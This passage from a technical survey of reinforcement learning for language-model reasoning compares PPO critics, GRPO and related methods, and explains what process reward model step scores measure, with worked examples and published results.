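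VinePPO beat PPO, GRPO and RLOO on two models and two sets of maths problems. Each iteration took up to twice as long as PPO's with the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long with the 1.1-billion-parameter one, but VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy 1.5 times as fast with the larger model and 3 times as fast with the smaller. The comparison shows that better credit for single steps helps, though the gain combines the effects of a more accurate baseline and the removal of noise from later steps. The answers had at most 1,024 tokens, whereas a reasoning model may write tens of thousands, and the number of continuations VinePPO samples grows with the number of steps.

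### Why PPO collapsed on long reasoning

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition problems with the usual PPO settings of $\lambda = 0.95$ and a critic initialised from a reward model's weights. Soon after training began, responses became much shorter and accuracy fell. The verifier checked only the final answer and was unlikely to favour short responses, so the push toward shorter responses had to come from the advantages.

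Yuan and colleagues traced it to the critic's initial weights. A reward model tends to score unfinished answers low, and earlier prefixes lower still, because more of the answer is missing. A critic initialized from it therefore predicts values that rise along the answer almost regardless of what the model writes, and the measured advantages were most inflated at the earliest tokens. When $\lambda$ is below 1, underrating unfinished answers also pushes the policy to stop early.

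Training then corrected the error slowly, because at $\lambda = 0.95$ the critic's targets early in a long answer contain almost none of the final reward.

Value pretraining addresses the poor start. The developer freezes the policy, has it answer many prompts, and trains the critic on the resulting rewards until the critic's error stops falling. In the ByteDance runs, the error fell quickly at first, as the predictions moved into the right range, and then slowly. Yuan and colleagues interpret the slow phase as the critic learning which tokens help. With value pretraining, the answers no longer collapsed. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, accuracy on AIME problems was 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Overfitting might explain the decline from 100 to 150 steps.

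The remedy for slow correction is to train the critic with $\lambda = 1$, so that it learns from the rewards actually obtained, while the policy keeps a smaller $\lambda$ to reduce noise. The table gives AIME accuracy with a context of about 8,000 tokens.

| Method | λ for the policy | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, usual settings | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| GRPO | none | 35.8% |
| PPO, pretrained critic with λ = 1 | 0.9 | 34.3% |
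| PPO, pretrained critic with λ = 1 | 0.95 | 41.3% |
| PPO, pretrained critic with λ = 1 | 0.99 | 41.9% |
| PPO, pretrained critic with λ = 1 | 1 | 29.4% |

In the 0.95 row, the policy learned almost entirely from the critic's predictions over most of a long answer, and it still beat GRPO. Those predictions must have contained information about which steps help, unlike those of the critic that Kazemnejad and colleagues tested.

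The table does not make clear how much the separate $\lambda$ contributed. Yuan and colleagues describe one run as lacking it, but that run has the same AIME score as the run with $\lambda = 1$ for both networks and is probably the same run. They report no run in which a pretrained critic continued to learn at $\lambda = 0.95$, which would show how much the slow correction mattered. They also argue that a critic trained with a different $\lambda$ adds no bias to the policy's update, but their derivation removes only the prediction that serves as the baseline. The predictions that replace later rewards remain in the formula, so the critic's errors still affect the expected update at any $\lambda$ below 1.

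With a context twice as long, the repaired PPO scored 48.8% on AIME and GRPO scored 38.9%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GRPO scored slightly higher, at 49.4% to PPO's 48.8%. Most of the training data was mathematical. The tables don't show the spread across repeated runs.

### Fitting λ to the length of the answer

With a fixed $\lambda$, the policy relies more on the critic the longer the answer is. *VAPO* (2025), also from ByteDance, sets $\lambda$ separately for each answer according to its length $T$:

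$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha T}.$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls how far ahead the estimate reaches, as a fraction of the answer's length. With $\alpha = 0.5$, $\lambda$ is 0.98 for an answer of 100 tokens and 0.9998 for one of 10,000. Wei and colleagues show that, for any long answer, the final score has a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at the first token. This weight is 0.14 for $\alpha = 0.5$, 0.51 for $\alpha = 1.5$ and 0.000045 for $\alpha = 0.1$.

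The rule can bias advantage estimates even when the critic is exact, because $\lambda$ depends on the length of the finished answer. With a fixed $\lambda$, an exact critic gives every token its true advantage on average. Suppose that ten tokens after a given token, the model takes either a correct route and stops at 100 tokens or a wrong one and stops at 1,000, with equal probability. The value moves from 0.5 to 1 or to 0. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the earlier token's advantage estimate gives the gain in the short answer a weight of 0.82 and the loss in the long answer a weight of 0.98, so it is about 0.04 too low on average. The bias is small here, and much smaller than what a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95 can cause when the critic is wrong.

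*VAPO* combines this rule with value pretraining, the separate $\lambda$ for the critic, and several changes from critic-free work, including DAPO's asymmetric clipping and equal weight for every token. A Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters trained this way scored 60.4% on AIME 2024, compared with about 50% for DAPO and 5% for plain PPO, and none of the repeated runs crashed. *VAPO* also adds a loss that trains the model to imitate its own correct answers. This loss doesn't depend on the critic's predictions, so the ten-point lead over DAPO can't be attributed to the critic alone.

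The simplest repair is to set $\lambda = 1$ for both networks, which removes bootstrapping. According to the survey *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), the Open-Reasoner-Zero project did this and matched DeepSeek-R1-Zero with a tenth of the training steps. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) describes a critic with its own copy of the Qwen2.5 base model and a randomly initialized value head. The critic used five times the policy's learning rate and made 12 updates per iteration. Training was stable without a KL penalty. Because the critic didn't start from a reward model, it avoided the cause of collapse that Yuan and colleagues identified.

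These results seem to conflict with the ByteDance table, in which $\lambda = 1$ gave the worst accuracy of the repaired runs. The projects differed in too many ways to isolate the reason, but setting $\lambda$ to 1 adds noise, and the harm from that noise depends on the number of answers averaged in each update.

### Changing the critic itself

An ordinary critic estimates the value of a prefix in one pass through the network. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* that one pass may be too little computation. Theorists have constructed decision processes in which computing the value is as hard as any problem a computer can solve in polynomial time. In one pass, a transformer of fixed depth can solve only a class of problems that most theorists believe is smaller. Widening the network doesn't remove this limit, but letting it write out intermediate reasoning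 does. Because the argument relies on specially constructed cases, it doesn't show that an ordinary critic can't compute the value of a half-finished maths solution.

Their experiment provides more direct evidence. They froze an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success, with ten runs at each size. Because the policy was frozen, changes in it could not have caused the critics' errors. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones, and the results at each size varied sharply with the random seed. Critics that reasoned in writing before giving a value improved more with size and varied less.

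The reasoning critic in Shan and colleagues' method reads a problem and a partial solution, reasons about the solution's progress and errors, and gives an integer from 0 to 10, which the program divides by 10 to get a value estimate. The prompt also states the policy's size and recent success rate. Even GPT-5 estimated values poorly without enough information about the model that wrote the solution. The critic first learns to imitate reasoning written by GPT-5, then trains on the policy's results, and finally trains together with the policy.

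On six maths benchmarks, training with this critic eventually overtook training with an ordinary critic and kept improving while the other methods levelled off. However, the critic has to write out reasoning for every segment it scores. Its scale is also too coarse for a single score to reflect a step that raises the chance of success by three percentage points, and Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps change that chance little or not at all.

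Shan and colleagues claim that value estimates, unlike step rewards, leave the training objective unchanged in expectation, which would make even an imperfect critic resistant to reward hacking. The claim holds when the estimates are used as a baseline, but not when they are used for bootstrapping.

If accuracy depends so little on size, developers can save memory by using a small critic, as OpenAI did for the largest InstructGPT models. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Kazemnejad and colleagues put the memory needed for a full-size critic and its optimizer at 112 GB. Wei and colleagues cite *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), which trains "mini-critics", as one of several critic-based methods with strong results relative to GRPO.

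Another approach gives the critic information that the policy doesn't have, such as a reference solution. Wei and colleagues name *Le Critique* and *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, both from 2026, as work on these privileged critics. The extra information doesn't bias a baseline as long as it is independent of the policy's next token given the prefix. A reference solution that existed before the model began its answer meets this condition, but a summary of the model's finished answer would not, because it would make the baseline depend on that token.

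Wei and colleagues tested the effect in their maths runs. Near the start of an answer, critics with and without the reference predicted the reward about equally well. By the last token, the critic with the reference explained 97% of the variance, compared with 53% for the critic without it, presumably because it could compare the answer with the solution. Yet the policies' average accuracy on five benchmarks differed by at most 0.3 percentage points. This may be partly because the reference improves predictions mainly late in the answer, after the decisions that settled the result.

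*Le Critique* also proposes a baseline that mixes the critic's prediction with a group average. Another recent method, EVPO, chooses between the two according to the critic's explained variance. That criterion is sensible because a baseline only needs to predict the reward, though explained variance is a poor guide to how well a critic ranks steps.

### PPO and GRPO at different batch sizes

Long tasks are another reason to keep a critic. A group baseline requires several attempts at each task, and one attempt by an agent can take dozens of turns. With a critic, one attempt per task is enough. SAO (*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization*, 2026) uses a critic to train agents on single attempts. It runs generation and training in parallel, so some attempts come from slightly older versions of the policy.

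Wei and colleagues point out that published comparisons typically use one batch size, 512 answers for VAPO and 128 for SAO, in a narrow set of domains. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, they varied the batch size, the amount of bootstrapping and the task across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of which trained language models. PPO and GRPO computed advantages differently but updated the policy with the same rule, which, like SAO's, ignores tokens whose probability has changed too much since the answer was generated.

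They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths problems, with answers of up to 4,096 tokens. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on tasks in a computer terminal, with up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. GRPO compared up to 16 attempts at each task. PPO made one attempt per task and used the full set of repairs, with a pretrained and privileged critic, $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets and a length-adaptive $\lambda$ for the policy. The table gives average test scores in per cent. A smaller $\alpha$ means more bootstrapping.

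| Task and answers per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Maths, 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Maths, 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Maths, 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Maths, 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Maths, 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal, 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
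| Terminal, 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal, 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO leads at the small batch sizes in both settings. In maths, at 1,024 answers per update, GRPO beats the heavily bootstrapped version of PPO and ties with the other two versions. On the terminal tasks, PPO leads by up to 5.9 points at 512 attempts, and the methods tie at 2,048. A researcher who tested only one of these batch sizes could conclude that critics help a lot, make no difference or do harm.

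The study also included two standard control problems: swinging up a pendulum and making a simulated animal called HalfCheetah run. Wei and colleagues set episodes to 5, 25 or 200 actions. On the pendulum, GRPO took the lead over heavily bootstrapped PPO at batches of 4 episodes when episodes had 5 actions, 256 when they had 25, and 65,536 when they had 200. On HalfCheetah with 200 actions, lightly bootstrapped PPO was still ahead at 65,536 episodes. GRPO therefore needed larger batches to overtake PPO on longer and more complex tasks, although HalfCheetah also differs from the pendulum in its rewards and mechanics.

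Bootstrapping contributed little to PPO's success in the control problems. With $\lambda = 1$, where the critic is only a baseline, scores on a scale from 0 to 1 stayed within 0.004 of those at $\alpha = 1.5$. The critics' inputs in these problems also included the reward collected so far in the episode. A maths answer scored only once, at the end, has no running total, so a baseline alone may help less there.

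### Alignment and noise

Wei and colleagues explain the crossover by the direction of the update. They compare the directions of the estimated and true gradients, because optimizers such as AdamW largely ignore a gradient's length. Their measure is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

The answer depends on two properties of a method. Its alignment $c$ is the cosine between its average estimate and the true gradient. Its noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of an estimate from one answer, divided by the squared length of the average estimate. For a batch of $B$ answers, the expected cosine is approximately

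$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

A larger batch shrinks $\nu/B$ but cannot raise the expected cosine above $c$. Bootstrapping usually lowers both the noise scale $\nu$ and, because of the critic's errors, the alignment $c$. GRPO without division by the standard deviation has $c = 1$, because including an answer's own reward in the group average changes only the length of the expected gradient.

The following values are invented for illustration. GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 400, PPO with heavy bootstrapping has 0.8 and 100, and PPO with light bootstrapping has 0.98 and 250.

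| Answers per update | GRPO | PPO, heavy bootstrapping | PPO, light bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 256 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 1,024 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 4,096 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

Write $c_P$ for PPO's alignment, and $\nu_P$ and $\nu_G$ for the noise scales of PPO and GRPO. With GRPO's alignment at 1, the two expected cosines are equal, and GRPO overtakes PPO, at a batch size of

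$$B^* = \frac{c_P^2\,\nu_G - \nu_P}{1 - c_P^2}.$$

In the illustration, the crossover comes at about 430 answers with heavy bootstrapping and 3,400 with light bootstrapping. As the two alignments approach each other, the denominator shrinks and the crossover moves to a much larger number of answers. Beyond the crossover the methods are nearly equal, similar to the ties in the experiments.

According to the formula, if a longer task multiplies both noise scales by ten and leaves the alignments unchanged, the crossover batch size also grows tenfold. In the control problems, going from 5 to 200 actions raised GRPO's noise scale from 13 to 533 on the pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 on HalfCheetah.

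To check the account, Wei and colleagues froze policies during training and estimated the true gradient of each from about two million episodes. The formula predicted the measured cosines with a median error of 0.003 on HalfCheetah and 0.015 on the pendulum. On HalfCheetah, PPO's alignment was below GRPO's at every checkpoint they compared, and with heavy bootstrapping it fell further as training went on. PPO had the lower noise scale in only 66 of 90 comparisons. In the other 24, the critic did not provide the noise reduction that is supposed to offset its bias.

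These measurements cover only small networks on control problems. When training language models, Wei and colleagues used AdamW, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight, and trained on many answers from slightly outdated policies. Both weaken the link between the cosine and actual progress. The language-model results follow the same pattern, but nobody measured the two quantities in those runs to confirm that they are the cause.

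### What the critic costs

A critic reduces the number of attempts needed but requires computation of its own. In one comparison on the terminal tasks where the two methods scored similarly, PPO with 128 attempts per update reached 33.8% in an estimated 91 GPU-hours, while GRPO needed 512 attempts per update and 342 GPU-hours to reach 32.9%. The PPO estimate omits about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining, which all the PPO runs shared. Adding all of it to this run would bring the total to 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's. At 2,048 attempts per update, however, GRPO matches PPO with 18–29% less computation.

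Neither estimate includes processor time for the sandboxes where the agents ran commands. This time grows with the number of attempts, so counting it would favour the small-batch PPO run further. Generating attempts accounted for about 80% of GRPO's GPU time, and each attempt would take more money or time if the agent called paid services or waited for slow software.

The terminal results come from a single training run for each setting. Their error bars come from repeating the evaluation, so they don't measure how much scores would vary between training runs. GRPO was also at a disadvantage with small batches. When all 16 attempts at a task earned the same reward, the program dropped the group instead of sampling a replacement as DAPO does, so the update used fewer attempts than its nominal size. Replacements would have helped GRPO but required more generation. Wei and colleagues used one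 starting model of 3 or 4 billion parameters for each kind of task and didn't vary the size of the policy or the critic, so the crossover points may be quite different in larger models.

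## What the step score of a process reward model measures

A process reward model (PRM) takes a problem and a partial answer and scores the latest step. Critics also score partial answers, and some PRMs, but not all, predict the same quantity as a critic. Researchers use the name PRM for models that predict any of three quantities: whether the step is correct, the chance of a right answer after the step (a value), and how much the step changed that chance (an advantage).

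In the running example, suppose openings A and B are both mathematically sound, but B leads into a long calculation in which the model usually makes a mistake. The table compares these openings with two steps that only restate the question and an incorrect step after A.

| Step | Correct? | Chance of success after the step | Change in that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening A | Yes | 0.8 | +0.3 |
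| Opening B | Yes | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Restating the question at the start | Yes | 0.5 | 0 |
| Restating the question after A | Yes | 0.8 | 0 |
| A slip after A that the model seldom notices | No | 0.3 | −0.5 |

Restating the question makes no progress, but it is scored as fully correct. Its value is 0.5 or 0.8, depending on where it comes in the solution, and that value is due to the earlier steps. Only the change in the chance of success gives it a score of zero. But that measure also penalizes B, a correct step, because this particular model can't finish what B begins. A better model would raise B's value without making B any more correct. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorts existing PRMs by whether their labels represent value or correctness, and notes that some recent ones, such as BiRM and DuaShepherd, use two outputs to predict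 both.

### Correctness, judged by people

The first step labels came from human annotators. Uesato et al. used them in 2022, and in 2023 Lightman et al. at OpenAI released PRM800K, a public dataset in which people rated the steps of GPT-4's solutions to MATH problems as good, neutral or bad. According to *Math-Shepherd* (2023), Uesato et al. found that step scores and outcome scores did about equally well on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, while Lightman et al. found that step scores did clearly better on MATH. GSM8K problems are easier and take fewer steps to solve, which may be why outcome scores did as well there.

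A PRM of this kind is usually a language model with a new output that gives a score $r_i$ between 0 and 1 at the end of step $i$. With a label $y_i$ of 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, training minimizes

$$L = -\sum_i \big[\,y_i\log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\,\big].$$

Most early work used the scores to choose among finished answers. Best-of-$N$ selection samples $N$ answers from a model, combines each answer's step scores into one number, usually their product or minimum, and keeps the answer with the highest number. Both combinations make sense if each score is the probability that its step is correct, since a single bad step is enough to invalidate a solution.

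Developers also choose where each step begins and ends. Many programs split an answer at blank lines, but Liu, Xu and colleagues describe others that merge neighbouring steps or place the boundaries where the model's confidence drops.

### Value, estimated from rollouts

Human labels are expensive, especially for mathematics that few annotators can follow. *Math-Shepherd* replaced them with labels computed from rollouts, which are completions of a partial solution. A second model, the completer, generated eight rollouts from the end of each step, and a program checked their final answers. A step's soft label is the share of rollouts that reached the right answer, and its hard label is 1 if at least one did and 0 otherwise. The method produced labels for about 440,000 solutions.

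The soft label estimates the value of the prefix under the completer. The hard label looks like a verdict on correctness but isn't one. If each completion succeeds with probability $v$, a step gets a hard label of 1 with probability

$$1-(1-v)^N.$$

With eight completions, opening B is labelled good 83% of the time. A step that leaves only a 5% chance of success is labelled good 34% of the time with eight completions and 96% of the time with 64. In *Math-Shepherd*'s check of 160 hand-labelled GSM8K steps, hard labels from four completions per step agreed with the human labels 86% of the time, and using more completions reduced agreement by adding false positives.

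The labels were good enough to help select correct answers. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model generated 256 answers to each MATH-500 problem, the *Math-Shepherd* PRM picked a correct one for 44.5% of the problems, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model and 39.4% for a majority vote.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team used the same method with more data and judged it much less favorably in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources and tested it with best-of-8 selection on seven test sets and with *ProcessBench* (2024), a set of 3,400 worked solutions in which a PRM has to find the first wrong step or report that there is none. The ProcessBench F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on sound ones, so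 a PRM that accepts every step scores zero.

| Source of labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | F1 on *ProcessBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The last three rows rank in opposite orders on the two tests. A majority vote, at 66.2%, beat all four PRMs at selection. Training on human labels gave the best results on the two harder parts of *ProcessBench*, even though those labels covered far fewer solutions, all to MATH problems.

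The reversal makes sense if the two tests measure different quantities. Best-of-8 is scored only on final answers, and models often reach a right answer through wrong steps. Among the solutions with right answers in *ProcessBench*, people found an error in 3.5% of those to GSM8K problems, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, the hardest set. A PRM that correctly marks such solutions down loses points at best-of-8. Zhang and colleagues conclude that rollouts are a poor source of labels for correctness, because the completer can recover from a wrong step or fail after a right one. Their argument is convincing, but it doesn't make the labels wrong as estimates of value. A critic trained on them could predict success well and still be bad at finding errors.

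The confusion also makes answer selection worse. Suppose there are two correct answers, one opening with A and the other with B. An accurate value model scores the steps of the first answer 0.8 and 1, and the steps of the second 0.2 and 1. Multiplying the scores ranks the second answer far below the first, although both are correct. Using only the last score ranks them equally. In practice, Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for PRMs trained on rollouts, while the product or the minimum worked better for those trained on human or model judgements.

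Their remedy was to keep a solution only if the rollouts and a 72-billion-parameter judge agreed on where its first error was. About 40% of the data remained, and training on it worked as well as training on the full set with the judge's labels. After filtering, hard labels did much better than soft ones. This is to be expected if the aim is to measure correctness, because a soft label gives a valid step a lower score when the problem is difficult.

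### Progress, measured with another policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that a step should be scored by whether it makes a right answer more likely, not by whether it is correct, because a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps on its way to an answer. They also reject the value as the target, because it mixes the merit of a step with how promising the prefix before it already was.

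Their argument starts from beam search, in which a program extends several partial answers step by step and keeps only the best few. Suppose a step after A lowers the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.75, and a step after B raises it from 0.2 to 0.4. Ranking by value keeps the harmful step and drops the helpful one. If the search had to stop there, that would be the right decision, since 0.75 is better than 0.4. The case for measuring progress rests on the steps still to come. A search that keeps only extensions of one promising prefix has nothing to fall back on if that prefix fails, so Setlur and colleagues add a term for progress to the value instead of replacing it:

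$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha\,A^\mu(s,a).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy that writes the answers, $\alpha$ sets the weight of the new term, and $\mu$ is a different policy, called the prover, whose chance of success measures progress.

The prover has to differ from the policy because the policy gradient already uses the policy's own advantages, so adding them again would only make the same update larger. Those advantages are also close to zero at nearly every step if the policy rarely solves the problem. A very strong prover is no better, since it can finish the solution from anywhere and no step changes its chance of success.

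One family of provers makes $K$ attempts and succeeds if any of them is right. Its value after a step is $1-(1-v)^K$, which is also the average hard label with $K$ completions. The table shows the difference in value between two openings under such provers, first in the running example and then on a harder problem where the policy succeeds 8% of the time after one opening and 2% after the other.

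| Attempts K | Gap between 0.8 and 0.2 | Gap between 0.08 and 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 32 | 0.0008 | 0.45 |
| 256 | 0 | 0.006 |

More attempts help on the hard problem up to a point and only hurt on the easier one. Setlur and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for an idealized update. The guaranteed improvement is larger when the prover's advantages vary more among the steps that the policy might take, provided that they don't conflict too strongly with the policy's own advantages. By this standard, a prover weaker than the policy can still be useful.

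To build a process advantage verifier (PAV), the developer samples solutions from the prover, completes them several times from each step, and trains a model on the resulting success rates. These labels are noisy. With eight completions before and eight after opening A, its advantage of 0.3 would have a standard error of about 0.23. Setlur and colleagues found that it is best to sample more solutions when the sampling budget is small, and to run more completions from each prefix when it is large.

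Setlur and colleagues tested PAVs on MATH with Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Beam search with the combined score was more than 8 percentage points more accurate than choosing among complete answers with an outcome reward model. It also needed less computation, though they give the saving as 1.5 to 5 times in one place and 5 to 10 times in another. A prover with four attempts did best, and for the 27-billion-parameter policy the 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover than the policy itself. The combined score also outperformed values alone in beam search, reaching the same accuracy with about an eighth of the computation. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using advantages, because the added advantage term also comes from a different policy. They also report gains from training a policy on the combined score.

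### Step scores from outcome labels alone

It is possible to get step scores without labelling any steps. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains a language model $\pi_\phi$ on whole answers marked right or wrong, and treats $\beta$ times the log-ratio between its probability for an answer and that of a reference model as the answer's reward. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so the reward splits into a score for each step $a$ after prefix $s$:

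$$r(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}.$$

The formula for the implied reward in section one shows what this score measures. If the log-ratios of whole answers match the outcome reward $R$ up to a constant for each prompt, then adding up the probabilities of every way to finish a prefix gives

$$r(s,a) = W(s,a) - W(s), \qquad W(s) = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{R/\beta}\mid s\big],$$

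where $W(s,a)$ is the same quantity for the prefix with step $a$ added. $W$ is a kind of value under the reference model. It is close to the average reward when $\beta$ is large and to the best reachable reward when $\beta$ is small. In the running example with $\beta = 1$, it is 0.62 at the start, 0.86 after A and 0.30 after B. Opening A therefore scores $+0.24$ and B scores $-0.32$, close to the true advantages of $\pm0.3$, and restating the question scores zero. An implicit PRM, as researchers call such a model, is therefore a measure of progress, at least in the ideal case.

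It is unclear how close real implicit PRMs come to the ideal. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* reports experiments that used 33,000 maths questions with eight solutions each and judged the PRMs by best-of-$N$ selection on MATH. Adding step labels to the training brought no further gain. Leaving out the reference model didn't hurt accuracy, which is odd if the score works because of the ratio. Zhang and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter implicit PRMs, both called EurusPRM, and measured an F1 of about 31 on *ProcessBench*. The two models also had the lowest best-of-8 accuracy of the PRMs compared. A measure of progress should be of some help in choosing answers, even if it is poor at finding errors.

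PRIME ("process reinforcement through implicit rewards") brings the idea into reinforcement learning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it derives the step scores during training from the outcomes of the policy's own answers. It combines them with the outcome reward, using RLOO's leave-one-out baseline without dividing by the standard deviation. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that PRIME needs outcomes that are simply right or wrong. The paper's own variant is for agents that act over many turns, and treats each action as a step. It learns from pairs of attempts at the same task in which one went better, and uses a recent copy of the policy as the reference model, so the score measures progress under nearly the current policy.

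### Written judgements and present accuracy

Many newer PRMs, including several listed by Liu, Xu and colleagues, write an analysis of a step before they score it. A program can read the score from the text or from the probability of a word such as "yes". ThinkPRM learns from long written checks of solutions, R-PRM learns from the judgements of a stronger model, and GenPRM also writes and runs code to test a calculation. These models take more compute to run, and writing an analysis doesn't determine which quantity they predict. StepWiser, for example, writes out its reasoning, but its training labels come from rollouts and reflect the change in the success rate.

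*ProcessBench* gives an idea of how reliably the scores reflect correctness in mathematics. The PRMs that Zhang and colleagues trained on their filtered labels reached an F1 of 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. On Omni-MATH, the larger one found the first error in 65% of the faulty solutions and accepted 79% of the error-free ones. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* still found Zhang and colleagues' Qwen PRM the strongest overall in its comparison, although its own method did 4.2% better on the MATH part. It attributes Qwen's lead to large-scale step labels. A general reasoning model can do better without special training. OpenAI's o1-mini, from 2024, reached an F1 of 87.9 when Zhang and colleagues prompted it to check the solutions.

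The hardest cases are solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. The 72-billion-parameter PRM located the error in 58% of them, while every PRM from other developers in the comparison did so in less than 30%. Four of those other PRMs also gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests that they had learned to check the result more than the reasoning. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) questions such tests and argues for judging a PRM by the policy it helps to train.

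### The process rewards inside GRPO

Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that GRPO has step scores whenever answers in a group begin with the same tokens, even though GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage.

In the running example's group (A-correct, A-correct, A-wrong, B-wrong), three answers share opening A, which has to mean the same tokens word for word. Each of the three pushes on the same probabilities, so only the sum of their advantages counts. If $P$ is the set of answers that share a prefix, $|P|$ their number and $\bar R_P$ their mean reward, the sum is

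$$\sum_{i\in P}\hat A_i = |P|\,\frac{\bar R_P-\bar R}{\sigma_R}.$$

The update is therefore the same as if a PRM had given the shared opening, A, the mean reward of the three answers that contain it, which is 2/3. B appears only in the failed fourth answer, so it gets 0. The group's rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are $+1/3$ for A and $-1$ for B. Over its three answers, A's advantages sum to $+1$, which matches the $+1+1-1$ of the ordinary calculation. The hidden scores estimate A's true value of 0.8 from three attempts and B's true value of 0.2 from one.

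The proof assumes that the loss divides by the total number of tokens, as in DAPO, because GRPO's original division by answer length would weight the three answers differently. It also assumes only one update per batch, so that clipping has no effect.

These scores are values, and GRPO compares all of them with the average for the prompt. If the three answers that open with A all then restated the question in the same words, the restatement would also get $+1/3$. An exact critic would compare the value after the restatement with the value after A and give the restatement zero. Once an answer diverges from all the others, its score is its own outcome, as in the usual description of GRPO.

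How much this matters depends on how long the shared openings are. Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on one set of maths problems. With groups of six answers, all but 12 of 6,700 groups had some overlap, and with groups of 36 every group did. But two answers count as overlapping even if they share only their first word. If two answers that have agreed so far pick the same next token 95% of the time, they have a 0.6% chance of agreeing for 100 tokens. A group of six has 15 pairs and will seldom contain such a match, while a group of 36 has 630 pairs and will contain about four on average. If the agreement rises to 99%, the chance for each pair is 37%. Long overlaps therefore need large groups or a policy whose answers vary little. In the experiment, the shared portion grew sharply as the model's accuracy levelled off. Other methods create overlap on purpose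 by branching several continuations from one partial answer.

Sullivan and Koller regard the factor $|P|$ as a flaw. If a shared opening has a below-average mean reward, GRPO lowers its probability once for every answer that contains it, even if one of them was the best in the group. Their variant, λ-GRPO, divides by $|P|$ so that each shared opening counts once. This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the one in generalized advantage estimation. However, the factor has a purpose, because an opening that the policy writes three times as often contributes three times as much to the expected reward. Removing it changes the training objective in favour of rare openings, which may help exploration. On five benchmarks, with two small models and two settings of the KL penalty, λ-GRPO scored higher than GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons, but many of the differences were smaller than the margins of error.

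## Step scores used as rewards

In best-of-$N$ selection, a process reward model only chooses among answers the policy has already written. When its scores become part of the reward, the policy learns to write whatever raises them. What it learns depends heavily on how the training program combines the scores of successive steps.

Suppose a PRM gives the exact chance of success after each step of the running example. One answer opens with A and ends correctly. A second states A, restates it five times, and ends wrongly. Restating A doesn't change the chance of success, so all six steps score 0.8. A third answer gives step A and stops, and a fourth opens with B and ends correctly. The differences column subtracts the previous score from each score, starting from the prompt's value of 0.5.

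| Answer | Step scores | Outcome reward | Sum | Sum of differences | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct ending | 0.8, 1 | 1 | 1.8 | +0.5 | 0.8 |
| A six times, wrong ending | six times 0.8, then 0 | 0 | 4.8 | −0.5 | 0 |
| A, then nothing | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | +0.3 | 0.8 |
| B, correct ending | 0.2, 1 | 1 | 1.2 | +0.5 | 0.2 |

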